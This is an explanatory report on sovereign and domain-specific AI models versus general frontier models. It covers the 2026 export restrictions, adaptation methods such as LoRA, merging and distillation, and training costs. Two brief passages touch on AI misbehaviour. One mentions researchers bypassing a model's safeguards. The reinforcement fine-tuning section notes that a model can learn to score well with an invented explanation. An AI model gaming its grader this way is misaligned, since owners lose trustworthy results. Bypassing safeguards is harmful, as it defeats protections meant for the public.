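# Can sovereign and domain-specific AI models keep pace with general frontier models?

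## Bespoke models and the reasons for building them

A handful of companies, most of them American, make the strongest general large language models and sell access to them over the internet. Governments, companies and armed forces also commission their own models for a language such as Cantonese, a profession such as tax law, or work that must stay secret. The general models improve every few months, so anyone paying for their own model has to consider how long it will be worth using.

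Developers train a general-purpose model on broad data so that it can do many kinds of task. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given date, so a model can lose that status when a rival releases a better one. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, treats the term as a moving benchmark. It puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, and says that Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also work on frontier models.

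A bespoke model is built or adapted for a single owner, country, language or field. The term covers sovereign models, which a government backs so that the country does not depend on foreign suppliers, and domain-specific models, which serve one field such as medicine. A health ministry's own medical model would be both. Politicians often use "sovereign AI" more broadly. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as national control over models, computing infrastructure and data together, and few projects reach that standard. *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, presented an Arabic-language model that the Chinese developer MiniMax had built.

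Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Chatham House, a London policy institute, defines them as what determines how the model behaves. After training, the parameters are stored in a file, and whoever holds the file controls the model. A company that keeps the file on its own servers and provides the model over the internet can cut off access, but if it publishes the file for download, making the model open-weight, it cannot take back the copies that others hold.

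Models divide text into tokens, each of which may be a short word, part of a longer one or a punctuation mark. Developers measure training data in tokens and usually charge by the token. Prices in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* start at $8 per million tokens that the user sends and $40 per million that the model returns. At those rates, a user who sends 100,000 tokens of documents, about the length of a novel, and gets back a 2,000-token answer pays 88 cents. A tax office that did this a million times a year would pay $880,000.

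Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token in a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. After a very large number of repetitions, the model has learned grammar, facts and some ability to reason across many fields. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on examples and graded tasks so that it follows instructions. They can build a model from scratch, starting pretraining from random parameter values, or adapt somebody else's finished model, called the base model. Adapting a base model is far cheaper.

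A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. One example, Humanity's Last Exam, consists of hard questions from many academic disciplines. In the results Anthropic published with Mythos 5.2, its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on this exam and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%, Fable 5.2 51.4% and Astra 41.4%. So different frontier models lead on different tasks. Scores also depend on how much effort the model may spend, which tools it may use and whether its safety filters are on. Each laboratory used its own tasks for one cybersecurity test in Anthropic's table, so those percentages are hardly comparable.

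### What "keeping pace" can mean

A government that wants its own substitute for ChatGPT needs a model that matches frontier models in every field, including law, programming and chemistry. This is the hardest standard to meet, and a bespoke model that misses it may still serve its owner well.

Another standard is a constant lag, meaning the number of months between the frontier first reaching a score and the model matching it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4, an open-weight Chinese model from April 2026, about eight months behind the American frontier, according to the think tank ORF Middle East. A developer that holds the lag at eight months does not fall further behind, but its users always work with what the best models could do eight months earlier. How much they lose depends on how much the frontier has improved since then. Between Fable 5.1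 and Fable 5.2, Anthropic's score on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, rose from 83.5% to 89.3%. Its score on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI system completes paid freelance projects to a professional's standard, rose from 17.9% to 41.3%. An owner one version behind would barely notice the difference when using the model to operate a computer, but would get less than half as many freelance projects done.

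The owner may also care about only one task, and want a model that matches or beats frontier models on it. A model that sorts customs declarations better than any general model has kept pace for the customs office's purposes, even if it cannot do other tasks. For some tasks, capability beyond a certain level is not useful. ORF Middle East argues that open-weight models need only be good enough for most company workloads, that Chinese ones already are, and that buyers then choose on price. Pak-Sun Ting, founder of the Hong Kong company Votee AI, told Gordon that governments do not need the most powerful models. Ting has a commercial interest in saying so, because he has a smaller model to sell them, but his point holds for routine paperwork.

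This does not hold when an opponent also has a model. A cyber defence team that could find every flaw attackers could find last spring is in trouble if attackers have a better model this autumn. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, was referring to this kind of contest when he told Nolan that the most capable models in drones and cyber security now make the difference between winning and losing wars. Even a short, stable lag may be too long for a model owner facing such an opponent.

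Votee says it trained its Cantonese model for around $250,000. Anthropic and OpenAI spend tens of billions of dollars, and a model trained on Votee's budget cannot match theirs in general ability. It may still serve a Hong Kong hospital better than a frontier model does, but only a test in Cantonese against current frontier models can settle that.

### Why owners build

Most people outside the field think first of language as the reason to build a bespoke model. Korean and Cantonese have around 80 million speakers each and Indonesian more than 200 million, but according to Gordon, none of them has a body of written training text comparable to that of English or Mandarin. Ting argues that Hong Kong's schools, clinics and police work in Cantonese, so an AI system without it is of little use to them. The telecoms company Indosat is building Sahabat AI for Indonesia's languages. If a frontier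 model becomes fluent in Cantonese, however, there is much less reason to build a separate one.

Building a domestic industry is a stronger motive in that respect. Gordon finds it strongest in the Middle East and much of Asia, where governments expect a home-grown AI sector to bring economic returns, and South Korea runs a state-sponsored contest for the best national model. If the return comes from companies and trained staff, a national model can be worth the money even if it trails the frontier. But it still needs users, who can compare it with frontier models.

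Cost per use is another reason to build a bespoke model. DeepSeek priced V4 at about one seventh of the price of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's model at the time. An owner who runs an adapted open-weight model on its own machines pays for hardware and electricity instead of a fee per token, which is cheaper only at high volume. In June 2026 the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government on AI, expected prices for the best models to rise because developers had heavily subsidised them. Its note *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) linked the expected rise to the planned stock-market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic.

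Confidentiality matters most in Europe, where the aim is to keep personal data local. Questions sent to a hosted model go to its supplier, which may store them. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30 days' retention of customer data so that its staff could study attempts to bypass the safeguards, and it conceded that the policy carried "real costs for us with customers". In December, 30 days was still the default for its Mythos models, but by then the company had announced a system that runs the safety checks on data in the customer's own storage. Suppliers can therefore meet part of the demand for confidentiality without customers having to build their own models.

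A model on the owner's hardware also works without an internet connection, which matters on a ship, in a remote clinic or on a network deliberately kept offline. Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper, that states should keep enough domestic capacity to continue critical services such as health care and national security if they lose access to outside computing power or data.

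The remaining reason to build a bespoke model is the fear that a foreign supplier, or its government, will cut off access. Until 2026 this risk was mostly hypothetical.

### The access restrictions of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company withheld it from general release. It instead gave access to members of a programme called Project Glasswing, who use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic named eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and added more than 40 others. When Anthropic proposed expanding access to 120 organisations, the White House blocked the plan, citing national security and a shortage of computing power, ORF Middle East reports. On May 5 a Singaporean minister, Tan Kiat How, told parliament that his government had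 no direct access to the model and should not assume it would get early access to every frontier model in future.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that the project was adding about 150 organisations in over 15 countries. A week later the company released two versions of a new model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners with fewer safeguards.

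On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees, access to either model. The order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

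The restriction was prompted by a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that weaker models already on sale, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic, as the restricted company, has an interest in this claim. If the claim is right, a user can lose access to a model because of an ability that other models share.

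The legal reasoning behind the order may matter for longer than the order itself did. Export controls normally apply to goods, software and technical information that cross a border. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Under the new interpretation, export controls could apply to any model that an American company offers to foreign customers over the internet.

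On June 26 the department exempted a group of "trusted partners" from its controls on Mythos 5, restoring access for more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group. The department lifted its controls on Anthropic on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1.

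Foreign users lost less than the political reaction suggested, at least in June. Like Americans, they had Fable 5 for three days and then went without it for nineteen. Every other Anthropic model kept working. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been stripped of the model. Chandler (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*, thought firms that had begun building on it had probably fallen back on earlier versions. His main source, the head of a British cloud company with an interest in the matter, spoke only of disruption that organisations "may have experienced". In South Korea, Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and the state internet security agency had received credentials for Mythos but had not started to use it, according to Shin (2026), in *US export controls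 on Mythos*.

Access to Mythos 5 was lost for longer. Techzine reported that some Glasswing members, including the industrial security firm Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview throughout, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, learned that the access Anthropic had offered it was no longer possible. American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) dates the confirmation of ENISA's access to September 10, three months after the model's release. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency did not receive. Europe lagged in this case because it lacked permission to use the model, not because of its engineering.

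Such limits did not end with the export controls. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that in September OpenAI reserved the model's most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers. In December Anthropic was still offering Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations. Whether a government orders the limit or a company chooses it, a foreign agency without access must wait or use something else. The Next Web reported that BNP Paribas and the French developer Mistral had begun work on a European alternative while ENISA was still negotiating.

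### The case for using foreign models instead

Song and colleagues, writing five months before the June order, make the strongest argument against answering such events with a national frontier model. The United States and China hold more than 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and most other states could not afford to reach the frontier and would be slow to get there. The benefits of AI come from using it widely in hospitals, offices and factories, and a country that settles for a weak national model to stay independent gives up those benefits. Song and colleagues therefore see refusing the best systems as itself a threat to sovereignty, which they understand as the ability to choose and to change course. They oppose trying to own everything, but still recommend small models fitted to local needs and some domestic computing power for critical services.

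The June order undermined the first item on their list of advice, which is to secure access to frontier models. The French AI and Digital Council concluded instead that Europe must do its own frontier research, since running American services in French data centres would not stop Washington from switching them off. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, also took the "kill switch" risk seriously. But she told Nolan that Europe should build smaller, more efficient models, and doubted that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of an all-out race. Her argument depends on the gap being that small, and it is larger on tests such as the Remote Labor Index, where one model version more than doubled the score.

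Others would divide the work between domestic and foreign models. A commentary for the German Marshall Fund, *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, calls full technological sovereignty unachievable and predicts that Europe will put national security data on home-grown systems while businesses stay with American technology. Ha Jung-woo, formerly the South Korean president's secretary for AI planning, wrote after the June order that countries should cooperate globally and also have "their own capabilities for when things go wrong". A model that a country keeps for emergencies can be well behind the frontier if it has to keep a hospital's records in order for three weeks, but it must be very close to the frontier if it has to find the flaws that an attacker's newest model will find.

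## Ways to make a specialised model

How close a specialised model stays to the frontier depends partly on how its owner makes it. Developers have six main methods, which range roughly from the most expensive, pretraining a new model, to the cheapest, looking up documents for an existing one. Some methods tie the owner to one base model, while others let the owner switch to a better one within days.

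### Pretraining from scratch

Pretraining from scratch sets every parameter in the model, using as much text as the developer can gather. The resulting model only continues text. Given the opening of a contract, for example, it writes a plausible remainder. It needs fine-tuning before it can answer questions reliably. The developer chooses the training text and doesn't need a licence for anyone else's model.

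A single field rarely has enough text to pretrain a model from scratch. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, searched the German part of FineWeb2, a large cleaned collection of web pages, for medical writing. They kept 5.1 billion of 234.8 billion words, about 2%. A model trained only on those pages would miss most of what people write about in German. Northeastern University's *Context Matters* (2026) gives the example of software that assigns invoices to accounts. A system trained only on invoices may learn which account pays for apples and pears, but it has no way to learn that grapes are also fruit. Developers who pretrain from scratch therefore need general text too, which puts them in direct competition with the frontier laboratories.

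### Continued pretraining

In continued pretraining, the developer continues training an existing base model on next-token prediction, using text from one field or language. Training usually adjusts all the parameters, and the model learns the field's vocabulary and facts.

The main danger of further training is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities. A neural network uses the same parameters for different skills, such as arithmetic, French and anatomy. Training only on medical text corrects only the model's errors on that text, so it can improve medical predictions while making arithmetic worse. The ability to follow instructions is especially vulnerable because ordinary web pages contain few instructions with replies. Developers can limit the damage by mixing in general text, stopping early, changing fewer parameters, or averaging the new model's parameters with the old one's.

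Doll and colleagues, most of them at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, tried averaging in their DeFineMed models, published in April 2026. They wanted a model that a German hospital could run on its own machines, as data protection rules encourage. Such models have to be small, and small models are poor at medical German.

To build the corpus, the team had a general model, Mixtral 8x7B, label about 260,000 German pages as good medical text or not. Three people checked 100 of the labels and found about 91% correct. The team then trained a much smaller classifier to copy Mixtral's labels and ran it over all 427.7 million pages. They set it to be strict, so about 95% of the pages it kept were medical by Mixtral's standard, but it missed about a fifth of the medical pages. That left 7.3 million pages.

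Three models were trained on two passes through this corpus: Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, with about 7 billion parameters each, and Mistral Small, with 24 billion. Training each of the smaller models took about three days on 64 graphics chips. All three models could already follow instructions, and training on web pages weakened that ability.

To recover it, the team merged each medically trained model with its own original. They took the same block of parameters from both models, treated the two blocks as arrows p (original) and q (medical) with an angle θ between them, and computed

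[sin((1 − t)θ) · p + sin(tθ) · q] / sin θ

At t = 0 the merged block is the original one, and at t = 1 it is the medical one. Values in between give points along the arc connecting the two. Because t varied from 0 to 1 across the layers, some parts of the merged model are almost entirely original and others almost entirely medical. Merging involves no further training and costs very little.

Average accuracy (%) on German-language tests, from Doll and colleagues:

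| Model | Medical: original | Medical: after training | Medical: after merging | General: original | General: after training | General: after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 | 47.7 | 50.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 63.4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 | 70.8 | 68.4 | 70.1 |

The two small models gained between six and seven points on medical questions, and the large one gained three. The adapted Qwen model still scored well below the 24B model that had received no medical training. Training Qwen on the same amount of unfiltered German web text raised its medical average from 59.1 to 61.7, so perhaps two fifths of its gain came from training on more German of any kind.

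In Doll and colleagues' tests, the 24B model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 65.0 to 53.8 during medical training, and merging raised it only to 56.9. This contradicts their statement that the medical models consistently beat their originals on general tests. The two 7B models improved on the same problems, so forgetting is hard to predict from the recipe alone.

Doll and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini judge which of two replies to a medical question was better. Against the unadapted Mistral Small 24B, Qwen2.5 7B won 9% of comparisons before adaptation and 31% afterwards. The adapted 24B model did worse than the original. The questions were machine translations, and the team warns that a model acting as judge may reward a familiar style over correct content. Mistral Small 24B also dates from early 2025, so beating it more often is weak evidence of how close a model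 is to the frontier.

Adaptation also introduced new faults. The merged Mistral 7B mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, compared with 12 for the original model, while the merged Qwen did not. The number of answers with spelling errors fell from 118 to 41 in Qwen but rose from 85 to 125 in Mistral. Both models became wordier, which Doll and colleagues attribute to the long-winded web text, and merging did not fix this. But invented facts and overconfident statements became rarer. Since the same method produced such different faults in two models of the same size, an owner who moves to a new base model has to run all the tests again.

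### Fine-tuning on examples

Fine-tuning on examples needs far less data. The developer supplies inputs paired with the desired outputs, such as past invoices with the account codes that clerks gave them, and training adjusts the parameters to make those outputs more probable. Google Cloud suggests at least 100 examples and says hundreds to thousands are typical. It also advises customers to improve their prompts first and tune only if errors persist.

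The result is a model that, according to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, "more reliably produces your desired style and content". A few thousand examples can teach a report format or a set of categories, but they contain few new facts. If they are unrepresentative of real use, the model will do well on them and badly on everything else. Google notes that tuning on examples skips the intermediate reasoning that newer models produce before they answer, and it recommends turning that reasoning off or down in the tuned model. This does no harm when the task is sorting documents, but it removes one of the main strengths of recent models when the task is a hard diagnosis or a tax dispute.

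### Low-rank adaptation

Most fine-tuning today changes only a small share of a model. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues proposed in 2021. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large rectangular tables of numbers, or matrices. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in such a matrix W. LoRA leaves W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

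W + AB

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. The product AB has the same shape as W. The developer chooses r, called the rank, and usually keeps it small. Training then adjusts r × (d + k) numbers instead of d × k.

If a weight matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16,777,216 numbers. With r = 16, the matrices A and B hold 65,536 numbers each, so training adjusts 131,072, or 0.78% of the total. One of the two starts as all zeros, so AB is zero and the model behaves exactly like its base when training begins.

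LoRA limits what training can change, because AB can shift W in at most r independent directions. That is usually enough to teach a tone or a format, but less likely to be enough for a new language. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* says that full fine-tuning has higher potential quality, while LoRA costs less and needs less data.

A and B together, called an adapter, fit in a small file. A hospital could keep one adapter for discharge letters and another for billing, and load either onto the same base model. But an adapter works only with the W it was trained with. To switch to a better base model, the owner has to train a new adapter, so a good set of examples and tests stays useful longer than the adapter does.

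### When medical tuning made a model worse

Fine-tuning a model on a field's text does not guarantee a better grasp of the field. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, September 2026) used terms from patients' records to compare Meta's general Llama 3.1 8B with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text. When picking a term's definition from five similar ones, the general model got 76.1% right and the medical model 74.1%, a gap within the margin of error. When deciding whether a word in a record was jargon that a layperson would not understand, the general model scored 58.8% and the medical model 53.1%, where guessing would give 50%.

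The two models disagreed on 565 words in the jargon test, and the medical model was wrong on 368 of them. In 367 of those cases, it called an ordinary word jargon, such as "tablet" or "addiction". It was also overconfident, making more high-confidence errors than the general model.

Keng and Sun looked for the cause by splitting each model's output into the contributions of its internal components. On the definitions test, the same four components were the most accurate in both models. Fine-tuning seemed to have left the knowledge where it was and amplified some components that favour the answer "jargon". When the researchers trained new weights for the components, the weight of one of these fell to almost zero and the medical model's score rose to 56.1%, still below the general model's. Their method measures only each component's direct effect on the answer, so fine-tuning may also have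 changed connections that the method doesn't detect.

This result comes from one pair of small models, and flaws in UltraMedical's training data or procedure could explain it. Keng and Sun tried to train a cleaner comparison model but could not produce one of adequate quality. Still, a buyer can cheaply guard against the same outcome by giving the untuned base model the same test before paying for the tuned one.

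### Reinforcement on graded tasks

In reinforcement fine-tuning the developer supplies prompts and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, the grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. In its simplest form, each update is

θ ← θ + η (R − b) ∇ log p(y | x)

where θ stands for the parameters, x for the prompt, y for the answer, R for its score, b for the average score and η for the size of the step. An answer with an above-average score becomes more likely and one with a below-average score less likely. Because the grader also scores answers that nobody wrote in advance, the model can find solutions that are missing from any set of examples. Google Cloud puts the typical data need at dozens to a few hundred prompts.

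Reinforcement fine-tuning works when a grader can tell a good answer from a bad one, as with program code that either runs or does not. If experts disagree about the right answer, the grader has no firm standard to apply. The model can also learn to score well without doing the job. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* uses the example of a model that answers questions about a company's security policy. Half the score depends on the right verdict (yes, no or needs review) and half on another model's rating of the explanation. An answer with the right verdict and an entirely invented explanation would still earn 0.5. The system's owner would probably want to give it zero, and would have to write that into the grader.

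### Distillation from a stronger model

Distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The developer collects inputs from the target field, has the teacher answer them, and fine-tunes the student on the pairs. If the teacher's weights are available, the student can also learn from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token, which carry more information than the finished text.

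According to Northeastern University, the main aim of training a small model on a larger model's outputs is to make a faster and cheaper model, and better predictions are secondary. The DeFineMed corpus relied on this method. Mixtral was too slow to process 427.7 million pages, so a classifier with 279 million parameters was trained on Mixtral's labels and processed them in about 400 chip-hours.

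The student copies the teacher's mistakes along with its skill, and it usually does well only on the kind of input it trained on. Distillation helps an owner keep pace because, when a stronger teacher appears, the owner can have it relabel the same inputs and train the student again. The student will still tend to trail the teacher, and it can improve only when the owner repeats the work.

### Retrieval without training

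Retrieval leaves the model unchanged. The owner indexes its documents, software finds the passages closest to each question, and the model reads them along with the question. Northeastern University suggests coding a new invoice by retrieving a few of the most similar past invoices with the codes that clerks chose. The owner can also give the model tools, such as a supplier database and a calculator to check whether the amounts add up.

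With retrieval, all the specialised knowledge is in the index, so the owner can correct an error by replacing a document and can switch to a better general model by connecting it to the same index. No other method makes it as easy to keep up with frontier models. Retrieval fails when the search misses the right passage or returns an outdated one, and the passages have to fit within the amount of text the model can read at once. It also adds no skill, so a model that reads Cantonese badly will read the retrieved Cantonese documents badly too. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the retrieved passages go there with every question.

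### Field experts inside general models

General models may already contain much of what specialised training is meant to add. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which some layers consist of many small networks, called experts. A router sends each token to only a few experts, which saves computing. Developers do not usually assign experts to subjects such as medicine or law, and any division of labour emerges in training.

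In April 2026, Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, looked for such a division in ten open-weight models with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters. For each field they marked the tokens in exam questions that had the most influence on the model's predictions. They then gave each expert e a score:

g(e) = P(e | field) × [P(marked token | e) − P(ordinary token | e)]

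An expert scores high if the router often chooses it for that field and if it mostly handles the marked tokens. The researchers then increased the router's weight for the top-scoring experts, without training anything. Boosting a single expert raised mathematics scores in all ten models, by 3% to 45%. Boosting about 1% of the experts raised four models' average scores across mathematics, biology, physics and chemistry by 1.5 to 14.5 points. All four averages were higher than with LoRA fine-tuning, which lowered the average of one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, from 63.4% to 60.5%.

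Some of these gains look fragile. In a biology test on GPT-OSS-20B, the best setting, which boosted twenty experts, raised accuracy from 76.4% to 78.7%, but boosting only five or ten lowered it below the original. Cutting the chosen experts' weight to a tenth instead of boosting it also raised accuracy, to 77.0%, so differences of a point or two may be noise. The largest gain, in chemistry on GPT-OSS-120B, started from an unusually low 50.2%, and LoRA and another steering method also brought the model to nearly 80%.

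Keng and Sun reached a similar result by another method, which makes the broader finding easier to accept. In the general Llama model, they found nine components that helped to recognise jargon in both medicine and materials science but did not stand out on an ordinary reading test. If general models already represent this much of a field's structure, specialised training has less to add, and its advantage may shrink further with each new general model.

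### Tuning a closed commercial model

When a customer tunes a closed model, the vendor keeps the weights and runs the training. The customer supplies examples or a grader, can sometimes choose the size of the adapter, and gets access to the tuned version. Unless the vendor agrees to a special arrangement, the customer cannot change the pretraining text, download the tuned model or keep using it after the vendor retires the base model.

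Google offers the widest range of tuning methods of the three leading American laboratories. Its customers can tune Gemini models on examples, on pairs of better and worse answers, or by reinforcement with up to 16 weighted scoring functions. Reinforcement tuning trains a LoRA adapter, and Google deploys the tuned model to an endpoint in the customer's cloud project, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*. When customers tune on examples, Google stores their data in the region they select but may run the computation in other American or European regions. A customer that wants tuning to stay within its own country would first need to confirm that Google won't do this.

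Anthropic's models are much harder to tune. When AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced the option, Amazon's cloud was the only fully managed service for tuning Claude. The only Claude model that AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists as tunable is still Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. The list includes no newer Anthropic models, such as Fable 5.2.

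OpenAI is closing its self-service tuning. It shut out organisations new to tuning on May 7, 2026, and those that had not recently used a tuned model on July 2. From January 6, 2027, nobody will be able to start a tuning job. The choice of models was already narrow. A user in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* pointed out that only GPT-4.1 models could be tuned with examples and only o4-mini with reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 and its tuned versions will stop working on January 14, 2027, three months after OpenAI announced the date, though owners will keep the examples they collected for tuning.

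Companies also tend to offer tuning for their newest models late, if at all. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer whose product ran on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that Google would shut that model down on June 17, 2026. Google did not yet offer tuning on examples for any Gemini 3 model, so the customer could move to a newer general model without the tuning or keep the tuned one until the shutdown.

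## What training and running a model costs

Pretraining a large model can cost ten thousand times as much as adapting a small one, but the same formula gives the chip cost of both.

### The bill for one run

Training a model consists almost entirely of additions and multiplications, called floating-point operations. The cost of a run is

cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilisation) × price of chip time

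Chip speed is the manufacturer's quoted number of operations per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed a run achieves, which is well below 100% because chips wait for data from one another and for repairs.

Developers estimate the number of operations in pretraining as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. In a mixture-of-experts model, N includes only the parameters that each token passes through. If each token passes through a trillion parameters, training on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations.

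Suppose a training run uses 10^26 operations on chips rated at 10^15 operations per second, the speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, at 40% utilisation. The run takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour it costs about $140 million, and a cluster of 30,000 chips would finish it in a little over three months.

Newer chips cost more per hour but are faster. Nvidia's B200 is rated at 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in the same number format, and twice that in a less precise format that some developers use for part of their training. The table assumes that a B200 rents for $4 an hour and keeps utilisation at 40%.

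| Run | Chip | Million chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | H100, $2 an hour | 69.4 | $139 million |
| 10^26 operations | B200, $4 an hour | 30.9 | $123 million |
| 10^26 operations | B200, coarser format, $4 an hour | 15.4 | $62 million |
| 10^24 operations | H100, $2 an hour | 0.69 | $1.4 million |
| 10^24 operations | B200, $4 an hour | 0.31 | $1.2 million |

A run a hundred times smaller is enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 20 trillion tokens. It takes eight weeks on 512 H100s, which a university or a mid-sized company could pay for.

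Adapting an existing model costs even less. Fraunhofer used 64 chips for three days on each of its small German medical models, or roughly 4,600 chip-hours, which would cost $9,000 at $2 an hour. At that rate, Votee's $250,000 for its Cantonese model would buy 125,000 chip-hours if the company spent all of it on chips. That is enough for about 2 × 10^23 operations, less than 1/500 of a 10^26-operation run.

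### What the final run leaves out

The formula covers only the cost of the successful final run, which a developer reaches after many smaller ones. Researchers test each change to the model, the data or the training procedure by training a small model with it. Most changes don't help, and some that help a small model fail on a large one. Large runs also go wrong partway through, and the developer has to restart them from a saved copy.

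Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, divides the spending of three AI developers into computing for research and development, other computing, and everything else. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies* gives dollar figures for the same three. Two of the developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese companies that listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Spending, billions of dollars | Anthropic | MiniMax | Z.ai |
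|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and development | 4.1 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Computing to serve users | 2.7 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Staff, data and everything else | 2.9 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Total | 9.7 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

The Anthropic column uses the company's own "optimistic" projections for 2025, which the news site The Information reported. The columns may cover periods of different lengths, so the shares are safer to compare than the totals. All three companies used more computing for research and development than for serving users.

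Anthropic's spending on research computing would have covered about thirty training runs of 10^26 operations each. Epoch AI lists seven Claude releases in 2025. Even if each had needed 10^26 operations, together they would have cost just under $1 billion, less than a quarter of that spending. Experiments, failed runs, unreleased models, and generating and grading training examples probably took most of the rest.

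Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for how labour and experiments combine:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

By this formula, a developer with as many good researchers as a frontier laboratory but a hundredth of its research computing would make original progress at about an eighth of the speed, since 0.01^0.45 is 0.13. The exponents are modelling choices by another writer, Ryan Greenblatt, not measurements. A follower can also move faster than the formula implies as long as others publish their methods, because copying a method takes fewer resources than discovering it.

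Frontier budgets have grown since 2025. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that, before its listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors it expected to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, including about $448 billion before the end of 2030. Much of this money will go to serving customers, so these figures don't show how much a follower would need to spend on training.

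### Algorithmic progress

Each year developers find ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. They clean the training text better, change the network's design, or make better use of graded tasks after pretraining. Researchers measure this algorithmic progress by how much the required number of operations falls each year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that a model's ability C depends on its training operations F as

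C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain from more computing and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the team compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta used the same recipe for all the models in a generation. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. If C stays the same, log F can therefore fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77, each year, which divides F by e^1.77, or about 6.

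If the cost of reaching a given result falls sixfold a year, a result that takes a $139 million training run today will take a $23 million run in a year and a $4 million run in two. A developer that accepts being eight months behind the frontier, the lag American government testers measured for DeepSeek V4, would pay about $42 million.

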